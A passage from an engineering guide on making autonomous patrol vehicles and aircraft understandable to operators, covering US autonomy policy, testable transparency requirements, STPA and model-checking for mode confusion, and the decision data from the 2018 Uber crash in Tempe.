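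In the bottom-up method, the engineer groups similar remarks from the interviews and turns them into user stories, which record who wants something, what they want and why. In one of the guide's examples, a planner wants a forecast of fuel use, with its uncertainty, in order to plan resupply. The reason helps the designer judge how precise the forecast must be. If tankers need a day's notice, a forecast for the next hour is too short. But a user story has no pass mark, so someone still has to add numbers to test against.

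Another approach is to grade transparency rather than treat it as either present or absent. The standard IEEE 7001-2021 defines levels that a buyer can specify, which leaves less room for dispute over what a supplier has promised. Tests with operators are still necessary, because operators may misread a display that has earned a high grade.

### What the rules require

Binding rules tend to be shorter and less specific than the guidance. The US aviation rule 14 CFR 25.1302 requires the behaviour of equipment that flight crews use to be predictable and unambiguous. The two words cover different faults. Suppose "hold" makes a patrol vehicle stop at night but circle by day. A well-trained operator could predict what the vehicle will do, but the word "hold" on the display would still be ambiguous.

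The main text for US weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The original version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), required the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, to "provide traceable feedback on system status", and to give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A May 2017 amendment kept the word "traceable", but the January 2023 replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires "transparent feedback on system status" instead. It also suggests clearly indicating which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform, as one way to make an interface understandable.

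"Traceable" and "transparent" ordinarily mean different things. Someone can follow a traceable "camera fault" warning back to a particular camera and reading, while a transparent warning lets the operator see what the fault means for the patrol. However, the 2023 glossary defines neither word, and Kahn (2023) judged in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that the update mainly clarified the policy and made no substantial changes. The new wording is therefore weak evidence that the department wanted a different kind of display.

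The department's 2023 directive still lists "Traceable" among its ethical principles for AI, which means that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how the department develops and operates it, supported by auditable data sources and documentation. Another clause requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, noted that this clause was new and linked it to the difficulty of understanding how deep learning systems, which learn their behaviour from data, work internally. Neither passage clearly requires a record from which an investigator could work out why a particular vehicle turned left at a particular moment, so a programme that needs such a record has to write its own requirement for the logs.

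The interface clause has other gaps. "System status" corresponds to the lowest level of the transparency model, so a developer could argue that a display with no reasons or forecasts, only position, mode and battery charge, meets that part of the clause. The clause also covers only "trained operators" and doesn't specify how much training they need, so a developer could meet it by lengthening the course instead of improving the display.

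The directive defines failure to include faulty human-machine interaction, so testers have grounds to report a misleading display as a failure of the weapon even when the software ran as designed. It also makes senior officials responsible for overseeing the writing of "concrete, testable requirements", though it leaves the writing to them.

The timing of the directive's senior reviews is a weakness. For weapons that need these reviews, three officials must verify before fielding that the interface meets the clause. Their earlier review, before formal development, covers human judgment over the use of force but has no separate item on whether operators can understand the interface. Developers who wait for the later review may discover a bad display when it is expensive to change. Some weapons are exempt from senior review, including certain supervised systems that defend bases against incoming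 attacks, but the design rules still apply to them. The directive doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, so it would apply to the patrol only if the vehicles carried weapons, lethal or non-lethal.

The directive's wording may change again soon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September. As of 13 August, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the January 2023 text unamended.

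The memorandum also mandates faster adoption of AI and reverses several Biden administration oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In a letter to the defense secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried revision could compress testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Engineers who cite the policy in a contract should first check its current text and include the date. A programme with its own measurable requirements will also depend less on the wording of the next version.

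### Turning "transparent" into a test

"The system shall be transparent" is a poor requirement because two honest testers could watch the same trial and disagree about whether the system had met it. A testable version names the user, the situation, the time limit, the measure and the threshold:

> When a vehicle leaves its assigned route on its own initiative, a qualified operator supervising three vehicles shall correctly state, within 10 seconds of the alert, where it is going and what prompted the detour. Operators shall succeed in at least 90% of cases across the agreed set of detours, with one-sided 95% confidence.

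The task determines the time limit. Suppose the car park is 60 metres from the fence and the vehicle travels at 2 metres per second, so it arrives in 30 seconds. Sending a stop command takes 5 seconds and the vehicle needs another 5 to halt, which leaves the operator 20 seconds to understand the detour and decide what to do. The engineers allow 10 of those seconds for understanding. McDermott and colleagues require alerts to come early enough for the operator to intervene effectively, and engineers can use a calculation like this one to work out how early that is.

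The threshold determines how many operators the test needs. If 29 operators each face one detour and all answer correctly, the result supports a success rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, because a display with a true rate of exactly 90% would produce 29 correct answers in a row less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If the testers plan to allow one wrong answer, they need 46 operators, and if they allow two, they need 61. Asking ten operators about several detours each is easier, but answers from the same operator tend to be similar, so they provide less evidence than the same number of answers from different operators.

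Even if operators understand 95% of detours, there is only about a 23% chance that all 29 answers will be correct. A test with about 180 operators would give the display roughly an 80% chance of passing. Services can rarely spare that many qualified people, so the authority may have to accept a lower threshold or less confidence. It should decide this before the test, as with the non-inferiority margin.

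"Qualified" needs a definition too, for example 20 hours of training on the system and none on the detours in the test. Testers also need to agree on the correct answer for each detour, based on what actually caused it rather than what the display showed. Otherwise, an operator who repeats a false explanation from the display would get full marks.

A developer can't guarantee what an operator will understand, so the specification should also include a design requirement that the developer can check without operators. For example, it could require an alert to appear within 1 second of the vehicle's decision to leave its route and to show the destination and the trigger. The authority still needs the requirement on operators' answers, because a display could meet the design requirement in tiny grey type that nobody reads. If the display passes the design check but operators fail the test, the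 specification was probably inadequate, and the buyer may have to pay for the change.

Predictability and traceability need the same treatment:

| Property | Vague requirement | Testable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | The vehicle shall behave predictably. | Shown a paused patrol scene, a qualified operator shall choose the vehicle's next action from four options within 5 seconds, and be right in at least 80% of scenes. |
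| Traceability | The vehicle's actions shall be traceable. | Using only the stored record, an investigator who did not work on the software shall identify, within one hour, the inputs, rule and requirement behind an action, for at least 18 of 20 actions chosen by the testers. |

A poor choice of scenes can make the predictability requirement meaningless. If the vehicle carries straight on in 80% of them, an operator who always answers "straight on" will pass without understanding the system. The test should therefore include a balanced set of actions and the situations where a wrong prediction would do the most harm.

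### When requirements conflict

If a programme lists everything it wants as a requirement, there may be no design that meets them all. McDermott and colleagues warn that their general requirements may contradict each other, and say they didn't mean all of them to apply to a single system. But one system can easily need two that conflict. They want a system to be predictable under all circumstances, but also to have several ways of handling the unexpected, to change its actions as the demand on the operator changes, and to adjust its behaviour to different operators. An operator who takes over a colleague's shift could find that the same vehicle behaves differently.

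Suppose vehicles on fixed routes find 80% of planted intruders, and operators correctly forecast the vehicles' next turn 95% of the time. With software that replans after every sensor reading, the vehicles find 90% of the intruders, but the operators' forecasts are right only 60% of the time. Which is better depends on what the operators need the forecasts for. If a wrong forecast only causes mild surprise, the service should use the replanning software. If an operator has to stop a vehicle before it enters a road with traffic, 60% is far too low.

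An operator can easily predict a fixed route, but so can an intruder who has watched the fence for a few nights. Engineers can sometimes avoid this trade-off by having the vehicle vary its route and show the planned route on the operator's screen, so that only the operator can predict it. McDermott and colleagues likewise want a system to make its changes visible as it adapts.

An announced route is only useful if the vehicle keeps to it long enough for the operator to act on it. A requirement could forbid the vehicle from changing the next 30 seconds of its route except to avoid a collision. At 2 metres per second, the vehicle might then travel 60 metres before it could turn towards a new alarm, so it will miss some intruders. It would miss fewer if the engineers applied the requirement only near the road, where the operator may have to step in, and let the software replan freely along the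 fence.

Reporting more about the system demands more of the operator's attention. One of the guide's observability requirements lists seven things for the system to report: goals, status, actions, progress, processes, difficulties and responsibilities. With three vehicles, that makes 21 items, yet the guide also calls for displays that people can scan quickly. The patrol display could keep most of the items one click away and interrupt the operator only for a detour or a fault. The 10-second limit helps prevent an overloaded screen, because operators who have to search through 21 items will probably take longer than that.

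The operator's authority can conflict with automatic protection. McDermott and colleagues require that a system let operators exceed normal operating limits when they judge it necessary, but engineers install a run-time monitor to enforce limits. The requirements therefore have to state which limits the operator can override. For the patrol, the operator might be able to exceed the normal speed to reach an intruder but never to reduce the minimum distance from people, and the display would have to show which limits are fixed. If the requirements leave this open, a programmer will decide it, and the operator may first find out when a vehicle rejects a command.

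## Finding interaction faults by analysis before testing with people

The interaction between a vehicle and its operator can cause an accident even when the vehicle follows its specification, its display shows the correct label and the operator follows the manual. Engineers can find many of these interaction faults on paper or by computer search before they recruit operators. This is worth doing because a fault that needs a rare sequence of events may never appear in a trial with people.

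Many interaction faults involve modes, settings that change how a machine behaves or responds to a command. An operator who loses track of which mode the machine is in, a problem called mode confusion, may give a harmful command or leave out a necessary one. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a 2013 review by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, traces mode confusion to displays that give too little feedback and to operators who misunderstand how the machine works.

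Engineers look for interaction faults in two main ways. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a group of experts examines the whole operation, including the people, for commands that could lead to harm. Formal verification of an interface is narrower in scope but exhaustive, because a program searches every reachable combination of what the machine is doing and what the operator thinks it is doing.

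### Analysing the loop that includes the operator

STPA treats safety as a problem of control. An accident can happen because someone or something gave the wrong command, or failed to give the right one, even though no part broke. The Department of Defense recommends the method in its 2025 guidebook and summarises its four steps from a handbook by Leveson and Thomas:

1. The analysts agree which losses matter, which hazardous states could lead to them, and which constraints would prevent those states. A loss can be anything that someone with a stake in the system values, so a failed mission counts as well as a crash.
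2. They draw the control structure, which shows every controller, what it controls, the commands it sends and the feedback it receives.
3. They take each command in turn, identify when it would be unsafe, and write a constraint for the controller that gives it.
4. They work out the scenarios that could lead to each unsafe command.

In the second step, the drawing shows the operator as a controller. The operator sends commands to the autonomous software and receives its reports, and the software sends commands to the aircraft and receives sensor readings. Each controller has a model of what it controls and a way of deciding what to do. The software's model consists of stored estimates, and the operator's is a mental model that depends heavily on the software's reports. Either model can be wrong even when all the equipment is working.

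Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, explain the method using an unmanned aircraft coming in to land. Its software can order a waveoff (abandoning the landing and climbing away), but a remote operator can override the software and force a landing. The third step covers four kinds of unsafe control action. In the table, the two entries about low fuel are from Bowers and Thomas, and the others are examples of how analysts might fill in the remaining boxes.

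| Kind of unsafe control action | Software's waveoff | Operator's command to force a landing |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give the command | No waveoff when a truck is on the runway | No forced landing when fuel is too low |
| The controller gives the command | Waveoff when fuel is too low | Forced landing when a truck is on the runway |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Waveoff after the aircraft is too slow to climb away | Forced landing before the operator has lowered the wheels |
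| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The climb ends before the aircraft has cleared a hill | The override stays on after a truck enters the runway |

The fourth step looks for causes, such as why the software would order a waveoff when fuel is too low. In Bowers and Thomas's scenario, the software estimates the crosswind at the landing site from the aircraft's sideslip at altitude (how much the aircraft is moving sideways through the air). The sideslip is high, and the software's rule is to wave off immediately if the crosswind is too strong. The rule doesn't account for fuel, and the software has no reading from the ground to correct its estimate.

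The operator could still save the aircraft by forcing a landing. But the software doesn't send the operator the crosswind figure, which the designers considered redundant, and a report from the ground indicates that the crosswind is fine. The software has also misleadingly confirmed the landing without considering the crosswind. The operator therefore expects the aircraft to land and doesn't intervene. When the aircraft climbs away without warning, the operator may ask it to land again, and it will abort again while the fuel runs down.

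Every component in this scenario worked as its designers intended, so a search for broken parts would miss the fault. The scenario also suggests repairs, such as showing the operator the software's crosswind estimate, adding a warning before an abort, and deciding whether low fuel should take priority over crosswind. In the terms of the transparency model, the display reported the aircraft's status but left out the reasoning.

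### The flight-test case

Bowers, of the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron, and Thomas, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied STPA before a July 2023 flight test in which a neural network flew an XQ-58A. The network's developers had trained it in simulation by deep reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. The aircraft and the network came from completely separate programmes, which made mismatches between them more likely.

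The test team already had three groups of safeguards. The aircraft's flight computer limited the size of the network's commands and switched the network off if the aircraft exceeded speed or altitude limits. The developers had trained the network to stay within limits and given its software a redundant cut-out. Test procedures allowed the remote pilot to disable the network at any time. The analysts treated the network as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and examined whether the safeguards would contain it.

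Bowers and Thomas's control structure included four people: a remote pilot, an operator for the autonomy software, a test conductor and the pilot of a chase aircraft. When they traced the feedback to the remote pilot, they found that the pilot could see whether "autonomy mode" was on but had no direct indication of what the network was doing. The mode could be on when the network was not in control, so a pilot who took the label to mean that the network was flying might leave the aircraft with nobody flying it. According to MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, which reproduces the original paper's abstract, confusion over who was in control could have been catastrophic. Bowers and Thomas recommended giving the remote pilot an unambiguous indication of the network's status.

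The analysts also found weaknesses in the automatic safeguards. The flight computer limited each command separately, so it could accept a hard pull-up and a fast roll that were each within limits but dangerous together. Its limits also took no account of earlier commands, and it could not stop the network from rocking the aircraft in growing oscillations. Testers could not easily change the speed and altitude at which the automatic cut-out worked, so they could not test it without taking the aircraft to its real limits.

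A scripted manoeuvre was supposed to make the return to human control safe by levelling the aircraft, holding its speed and then giving control to the remote pilot. The analysis found that the manoeuvre introduced unforeseen risks. The abstract doesn't specify them, but one might be flying straight and level when the chase aircraft is directly ahead.

The Department of Defense reports that the team found 50 additional safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures as a result. The analysis took place after the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, so those processes had missed or left open all 50. This is good evidence that STPA can add something to a conventional review, but weaker evidence that it is better than other methods, because no second team spent the same number of days looking for faults in the same aircraft with another method. The three STPA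 sessions took 11 days, including training, and 11 more days of ordinary review might have revealed some of the issues. The department's account also doesn't rank the issues by severity or estimate how many would have caused trouble in flight.

Bowers and Thomas say that some issues needed "band-aids" because the design was already fixed when the team did the analysis, and that adding or changing test procedures tends to be a heavy-handed remedy. If the display doesn't show who is flying, for example, a procedure can require the pilot to ask over the radio, but the pilot then has to remember to ask and wait for an answer. Bowers and Thomas recommend doing STPA during design, with at least five days for a detailed analysis and with testers, operators and system specialists present.

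The Department of Defense warns that the quality of STPA's results can vary widely with the analysts' skill and with which experts take part. STPA also doesn't directly estimate the probability or severity of an accident. Unless analysts add these estimates, a manager with a list of 50 issues can't tell from it which one to fix first. Analysts also don't know when the list is complete, because they have to think of the scenarios themselves.

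Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is often more systematic than the usual alternative. Eisen, in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis as a Practical Tool*, argued that flight testers generally identify hazards by brainstorming and other fragmentary methods, which can leave critical gaps. Interest in STPA has spread in aviation. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, sponsored a report on a joint effort by civil aviation authorities to learn and evaluate the method. MacCafferty and Bumgardner (2024), in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, examined its use in another flight-test programme.

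Researchers have also extended STPA to cover coordination between several controllers, in a method called STPA-Coordination. On the night patrol, for example, two operators might give no unsafe commands but each assume that the other was watching the third vehicle. At the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, Simonsen and Berby applied the method to missions with several drones. Observations of the missions had revealed poor communication, unclear roles and mismatches between what the operators and the autonomous agents intended. *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to human-autonomy teams.

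### Searching every combination of machine and operator

STPA might lead an analyst to suspect that a label such as "autonomy mode" is ambiguous. Formal verification can prove whether it is, provided that the analyst can describe the machine and the operator's expectations precisely enough. Michael Heymann of the Technion in Israel and Asaf Degani of NASA developed a method for this, which they published in 2002. Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, describe the four things it needs:

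- A model of the machine lists its modes and the events that move it from one mode to another.
- The task specification sorts the modes into classes that the operator must be able to tell apart.
- The interface consists of the operator's controls and the modes and events that the display shows.
- The user model describes how the machine works according to the manual and training, in terms of what the display shows.

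A program then runs the machine and the user model side by side. Suppose the machine is in mode q and the user model is in state p. If an event that the operator can observe moves the machine to q′, the user model has to move too, and the pair changes from (q, p) to (q′, p′). If the event is hidden, only the machine moves and the pair becomes (q′, p). The program starts with the initial pair and follows every possible event until it finds no new pairs.

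The analysis looks for three kinds of fault. In an error state, the operator's model puts the machine in the wrong class. In a blocking state, the machine can make a change that appears on the display but is missing from the operator's model. In an augmenting state, the operator's model includes a change that the machine can't make.

An aircraft might have three modes: in HOLD it circles, in TRANSIT it flies to its next search area, and in RETURN it flies home. The display shows "HOLD" in the first mode and "AUTO" in the other two. The operator has to be able to tell whether the aircraft is holding or moving, and which it will be doing after the next command.

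The operator has one button, marked GO, which switches the aircraft between HOLD and TRANSIT. If the radio link fails during TRANSIT, the software changes to RETURN without an alert, and the aircraft keeps flying home after the link recovers. Pressing GO in RETURN makes the aircraft resume TRANSIT. But the manual describes GO only as switching between holding and moving, so the operator's model has two states, HOLD and AUTO.

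| Event | Aircraft's mode | Operator's model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | HOLD | HOLD | Correct |
| Operator presses GO | TRANSIT | AUTO | Correct, because the aircraft is moving |
| Link fails briefly and recovers | RETURN | AUTO | Correct, because the aircraft is still moving |
| Operator presses GO | TRANSIT | HOLD | Error, because the operator expects the aircraft to hold but it flies on |

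The program finds the error after reaching four of the six possible pairs. The label is accurate, since the aircraft is moving whenever the display shows "AUTO". But pressing GO while "AUTO" is showing sometimes stops the aircraft and sometimes doesn't, and the operator can't tell which will happen.

After the last press the display still shows "AUTO", so an attentive operator may notice that the aircraft hasn't stopped. That operator will probably press GO again, and this time the aircraft will hold, so they may conclude that the first press didn't register and never report the fault. An operator who looks away after the first press will think the aircraft is circling when it is flying towards the next search area.

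Small changes to the design would produce the other two kinds of fault. If the display showed a "link lost" message that the manual didn't mention, the pair (TRANSIT, AUTO) would be a blocking state, because the operator's model wouldn't include the message. If the software ignored GO during RETURN, (RETURN, AUTO) would be an augmenting state, because the operator's model would allow a command that the aircraft didn't accept.

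Adding a third label, "RETURN", to the display removes the original error. A revised manual explains that pressing GO in RETURN resumes TRANSIT. When the link fails, the aircraft and the operator's model both move to RETURN. When the operator presses GO, both move to TRANSIT, and the operator knows that a second press is needed to make the aircraft hold. Of the nine possible pairs, the program can reach only (HOLD, HOLD), (TRANSIT, TRANSIT) and (RETURN, RETURN), which are all correct. It also finds no blocking or augmenting states.

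The new label wouldn't help much without the revised manual. An operator who still believed that GO always stops a moving aircraft would press it even when it was labelled "RETURN", expecting HOLD, and the aircraft would fly on as before. Verification therefore has to cover the manual and the training as well as the screen, and engineers have to repeat it when any of the three changes.

Engineers could instead change the button so that GO makes the aircraft hold from either TRANSIT or RETURN. The original two labels would then pass the check, and the operator would have less to learn. But the operator still couldn't tell from "AUTO" that the aircraft was flying home. The labels would pass anyway because the task specification only requires the operator to distinguish holding from moving. If a commander needs to know that the aircraft has abandoned its search, the analyst has to put that in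 the specification.

Heymann and Degani illustrate the same fault with a simplified vehicle transmission. It has eight internal modes grouped into low, medium and high speeds, and the driver pushes a lever up to change to a higher speed. In two of the three low modes, pushing the lever up selects medium, but in the third it selects high. A display that shows only "LOW" is accurate but doesn't let the driver predict which speed the lever will select. Splitting the label into "LOW-1" and "LOW-2" solves the problem without showing all eight modes.

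Heymann and Degani's procedure, which can run automatically, looks for the smallest description of the machine that still lets the operator do the specified tasks correctly. This partly resolves the conflict between reporting more and overloading the operator. The procedure determines what information the operator needs and when, but other methods are needed to choose the size, colour and position of the labels.

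### What model checkers have found

The program in the three-mode example is a simple model checker. A full model checker searches every reachable state of a model for violations of a stated property. When it finds one, it produces a counterexample, the sequence of events that led to the violation. A designer can replay the sequence, as in the table above, and see where the operator's expectations stop matching the machine's behavior.

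Bolton and colleagues describe a good example involving an infusion pump, which delivers medicine into a patient's vein. The analysts identified three messages on the top line of the pump's screen that meant it was delivering medicine. They then checked this property:

AG (infusing ⇔ message 1 ∨ message 2 ∨ message 3)

AG means "in every state the device can reach", ⇔ means "if and only if", and ∨ means "or". The pump should therefore show one of the three messages whenever it is delivering medicine and at no other time. The check failed, producing a counterexample in which someone presses a function key during an infusion and replaces the top line with a different message. A nurse who looked at that line would have no sign that medicine was flowing.

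The same approach can show that a device has a desirable property. For a medical syringe pump with 54 interface states, analysts checked whether a user could get from each state to every other state. All 2,862 of these properties held. A person could hardly test so many by hand. The result doesn't show, however, that users would work out how to get from one state to another.

Aircraft provide the best-known examples of mode confusion. In the MD-88 airliner, a pilot can set a target altitude and choose one of several modes for climbing to it. If the pilot has armed the altitude capture function, the autopilot should level the aircraft off at the target. Researchers have linked the interaction between these modes to cases where pilots misunderstood what the autopilot would do and the aircraft broke its altitude clearance, which could take it into another aircraft's airspace. Model checkers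 reproduced the conditions for such violations using simplified models of the autopilot and of a pilot's understanding of it. A later analysis found a known problem with the speed protection of an older version of the Airbus A320.

These aircraft results are less impressive because the researchers already knew about the problems. Reproducing a known fault is a fair test of whether a method works, but someone who knows the fault may build a model with exactly the details needed to find it. The results would be stronger if the checkers had found the faults before the aircraft entered service. The infusion-pump result is closer to what a certifier needs because it came from checking a general list of properties associated with mode confusion.

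Some analysts have modelled what users know about reaching their goals, instead of how users think the machine works. This approach found several potential mode confusions in the controls of an electric wheelchair and in a telephone system. In the telephone example, two features are reasonable separately, and the fault appears only when a goal needs both. A caller with call waiting knows that they can put one person on hold and speak to another, but some systems prevent callers from putting an emergency number on hold. If a caller puts someone who needs help on hold and rings the emergency services, the caller can't then put the emergency operator on hold to pass on instructions.

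Bolton and colleagues found that checking an interface by itself scales fairly well, but adding a model of the operator makes the search larger, so the published models of machine and operator together were fairly simple. Continuous quantities such as speed and height are even harder to include, and techniques available at the time of the review could handle about half a dozen at most. Analysts can replace exact heights with categories such as "below target" and "at target", but if the model is too coarse, they can miss real faults or report faults that don't exist.

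Theorem proving avoids some of these limits on size because an expert constructs a mathematical proof with the help of software, instead of having a program visit every state. This takes much more skilled work, and Bolton and colleagues think it less likely to reveal faults that the analyst didn't anticipate. The Department of Defense also warns that formal verification needs costly expertise and can take a lot of computing for large systems. A programme with a limited budget might do best to use STPA on the whole operation and a model checker on the few displays and controls where confusion would be most dangerous.

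### What a proof leaves open

The proof for the corrected three-mode aircraft shows that an operator who reads every label and remembers every rule will not be surprised by the result of pressing GO, but it doesn't show that any real operator does this. The user model in Heymann and Degani's method comes from manuals and training, but Bolton and colleagues cite the psychologist Donald Norman's view that people's mental models are incomplete, unstable and too simple. Researchers have tried to build more realistic models from questionnaires, but a questionnaire may not reveal what someone will assume under pressure.

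Analysts can model what operators forget. Javaux started with a complete model of what a pilot needs to know about an autopilot, then let the rarely used parts decay. The weakened model led to mode confusion in rare conditions. The same could happen with the "RETURN" label. If the link fails only once a year, an operator may remember that GO stops a moving aircraft but forget that it works differently in RETURN.

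Analysts can therefore run the search several times with different user models, for example one based on the manual, one with the RETURN rule missing and one based on interviews with experienced operators. Each error shows which belief the operator must hold to stay safe. Testers can later check whether operators hold those beliefs, and can use the counterexamples as test scenarios. If operators need a perfect memory to use the button safely, engineers should probably change the button.

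The proof also assumes that the operator notices the label as soon as it changes, so its result would be the same even if the operator checked the screen only once a minute. Trials of handovers and rare failures are needed to measure how quickly people notice and react. The display may also lag. If the link recovers and the operator presses GO before the screen has updated from "TRANSIT" to "RETURN", the aircraft flies on and the original error recurs. An analyst can include this delay in the model, but only if they think of it.

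Neural networks are harder to analyse this way. The three-mode search relied on a list of the modes and the rules for changing between them, but a neural network doesn't come with a readable list of either. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) points out that formal verification of a complex system often has to use a model instead of the system itself, and that designers can't model features of the environment that they don't know about. A model fitted to a network's recorded behaviour might be wrong in situations that the recordings didn't include.

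In some designs, engineers can leave the network out of the proof. Suppose conventional software chooses between HOLD, TRANSIT and RETURN, and the network only steers the aircraft within each mode. The proof about the labels is then valid whatever the network does, but it doesn't show that an aircraft in HOLD will circle. If the network steers the aircraft away from the holding area, the display will still show "HOLD" and the operator's model will match the display, although both are wrong about what the aircraft is doing.

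If the network also chooses the mode, the analyst can assume that it may switch at any time, much as Bowers and Thomas assumed that theirs could do anything. The operator can keep track of the current mode as long as the display indicates every switch. But the operator can't predict the next mode, so the design fails any requirement for prediction, even if the trained network would almost always behave sensibly. Analysis under this cautious assumption can show that safeguards are adequate, but testers need evidence about the particular network to show that it is predictable.

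Engineers can also put a run-time monitor around the neural network. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) describes itself as the first application of STPA to such a design. An interface proof can treat each of the monitor's interventions as another mode change, as long as the display shows it and the manual explains it.

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook treats formal verification as one part of a larger assurance case, and says it may not suit parts of an autonomous system that interact with the physical world in complex ways. That limit is sensible for a learned controller, especially one that keeps learning in service. Leahy and colleagues suggest that such a system should detect when a change has weakened its original verification and warn its users. It might also run new tests on itself, but engineers would have to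 verify the software that runs them.

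## Checking that displays and records match what the system did

An interface proof assumes that the display is accurate. Testers can check this before they recruit operators by comparing what the system displayed and stored with what it did.

### Two meanings of traceability

Engineers use "traceability" to mean two things. Requirement traceability links each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. Decision traceability links a particular action to the inputs and reasons that produced it. A programme needs both, as a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows.

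On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data to work out why it hadn't braked hard.

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next three seconds the classification switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". After each change, the software calculated her path without using her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would either stay still or travel along the next lane. The NTSB's final report found that the software identified an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.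 A rule then suppressed braking for one second so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over.

Requirement traceability starts from the rule instead of the crash. An engineer would look for the requirement behind the one-second delay, the code that implemented it and the tests that covered it. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because the software might detect hazards that didn't exist and make extreme manoeuvres to avoid them. The same check might have exposed a gap elsewhere in the design. The software assigned pedestrians an explicit goal, such as crossing the road, only when they were near a crosswalk. A reviewer could have asked for a requirement covering people who cross elsewhere, and for a test of it.

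Removing the delay could not have stopped the car in time. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. To stop in time, the software had to identify the danger nearly a second earlier than it did, when it was still predicting that a bicycle would travel along the next lane.

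### What a decision record needs

While the investigation was still under way, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) listed possible explanations for the crash in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*. The software might have mistaken the pedestrian for something harmless, misjudged her position or wrongly predicted that she would be out of the way. Or it might have recognised the danger and left the operator to respond. Each fault needs a different repair, but to a bystander they all look like a car that doesn't brake. The data eventually pointed to unstable classification, bad prediction and a design that left emergencies to the operator.

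The table lists what investigators need to reconstruct a decision, with the corresponding information from the Tempe crash. The details of the swerve and the alert come from *Blind Spot*, a short account by the education company DeepLearning.AI, and the rest come from the NTSB.

| What to record | What the Tempe data showed |
|---|---|
| Sensor inputs | Radar, camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser light) |
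| The internal picture of the world | Each classification of the pedestrian and each predicted path |
| Options considered | A plan to swerve round her, which the software made 1.5 seconds before impact and then dropped |
| Option chosen | A gradual slowdown instead of maximum braking |
| Software version | 2018.071.3p1 |
| What the operator saw and heard | An alert about 0.2 seconds before impact |
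| What the operator did | Looked down until about 1 second before impact, then steered left 0.02 seconds before it |

All of this has to be timed against one clock. The operator looked up before the alert, so something else must have prompted her. If the clock on the camera that filmed her had been a second off, investigators might have put the two events in the wrong order and concluded that the alert had worked.

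The version number should cover the learned parameters, maps and settings as well as the code, because a change to any of them can change a decision. With the right version and the original sensor data, engineers can rerun an event or see what newer software would have done. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. A rerun that confirmed such a claim would still be weak evidence about other crashes, because the developers knew which case they had to fix.

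The internal picture is the hardest part to check. Suppose a patrol operator misses an intruder. Following an example from Sparrow and colleagues, the fault could lie in any of five places:

- The sensor didn't detect the intruder.
- The software detected the intruder but classified them as an animal.
- The software classified them correctly but concluded that the operator didn't need an alert.
- The software sent an alert in a form that was easy to overlook.
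- The operator missed a perfectly good alert.

If a log contains only the alerts, testers can't tell the first three apart. They need to see how the software represented the fence at that moment and compare that with what was actually there, for instance by using the positions of trackers worn by the planted intruders.

A display or record can also be accurate but incomplete. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that brakes badly on ice because its software has no information about temperature. Every entry in its log might be correct, so engineers who looked only for wrong entries would miss the problem. Fixing it might mean adding a sensor.

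### Cognitive instrumentation

The Department of Defense uses the term cognitive instrumentation for recording and analysing a system's perception, reasoning and planning. Its 2025 guidebook describes tools built into the system that record sensor readings, the system's internal representation of its surroundings and how it reached each decision, in tests and in operation. Other software displays the results, for example by highlighting where the system was uncertain. Testers then change the scenario and see how the internal data change. The aim is to distinguish between coding errors, inadequate algorithms, insufficient training data and faulty sensors, any of which might produce the same bad behaviour.

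The guidebook warns that the volume of data may be overwhelming. Four high-definition cameras recording ten uncompressed frames a second produce about 250 megabytes per second, or roughly 7 terabytes per vehicle in an eight-hour night. A programme could keep the much smaller log of decisions for the whole night and save the raw images only around alerts and faults and during some randomly chosen periods. The random periods would preserve a few of the images testers need most, those of intruders the vehicle missed, because a missed intruder raises no alert. In a planned trial, testers can also save the periods when they know an intruder was at the fence.

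Cost also limits recording, because engineers have to design its internal framework and specialists have to interpret the results. A recorder can also affect how the system behaves. In Uber's test cars, a problem with data recording could cause the software to disengage suddenly and return control to the operator. This kept the car from driving itself without a record, but an abrupt handover may be more dangerous than a gap in the data.

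The most serious limit is that engineers may not understand what they have recorded. They can log every number inside a neural network and still not know whether it reacted to a person or to the person's shadow. The guidebook says AI components may need separate explanation tools. It calls cognitive instrumentation an emerging solution and says resources for it are lacking, so a programme that adopts it will probably have to build much of it.

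### Testing a displayed reason

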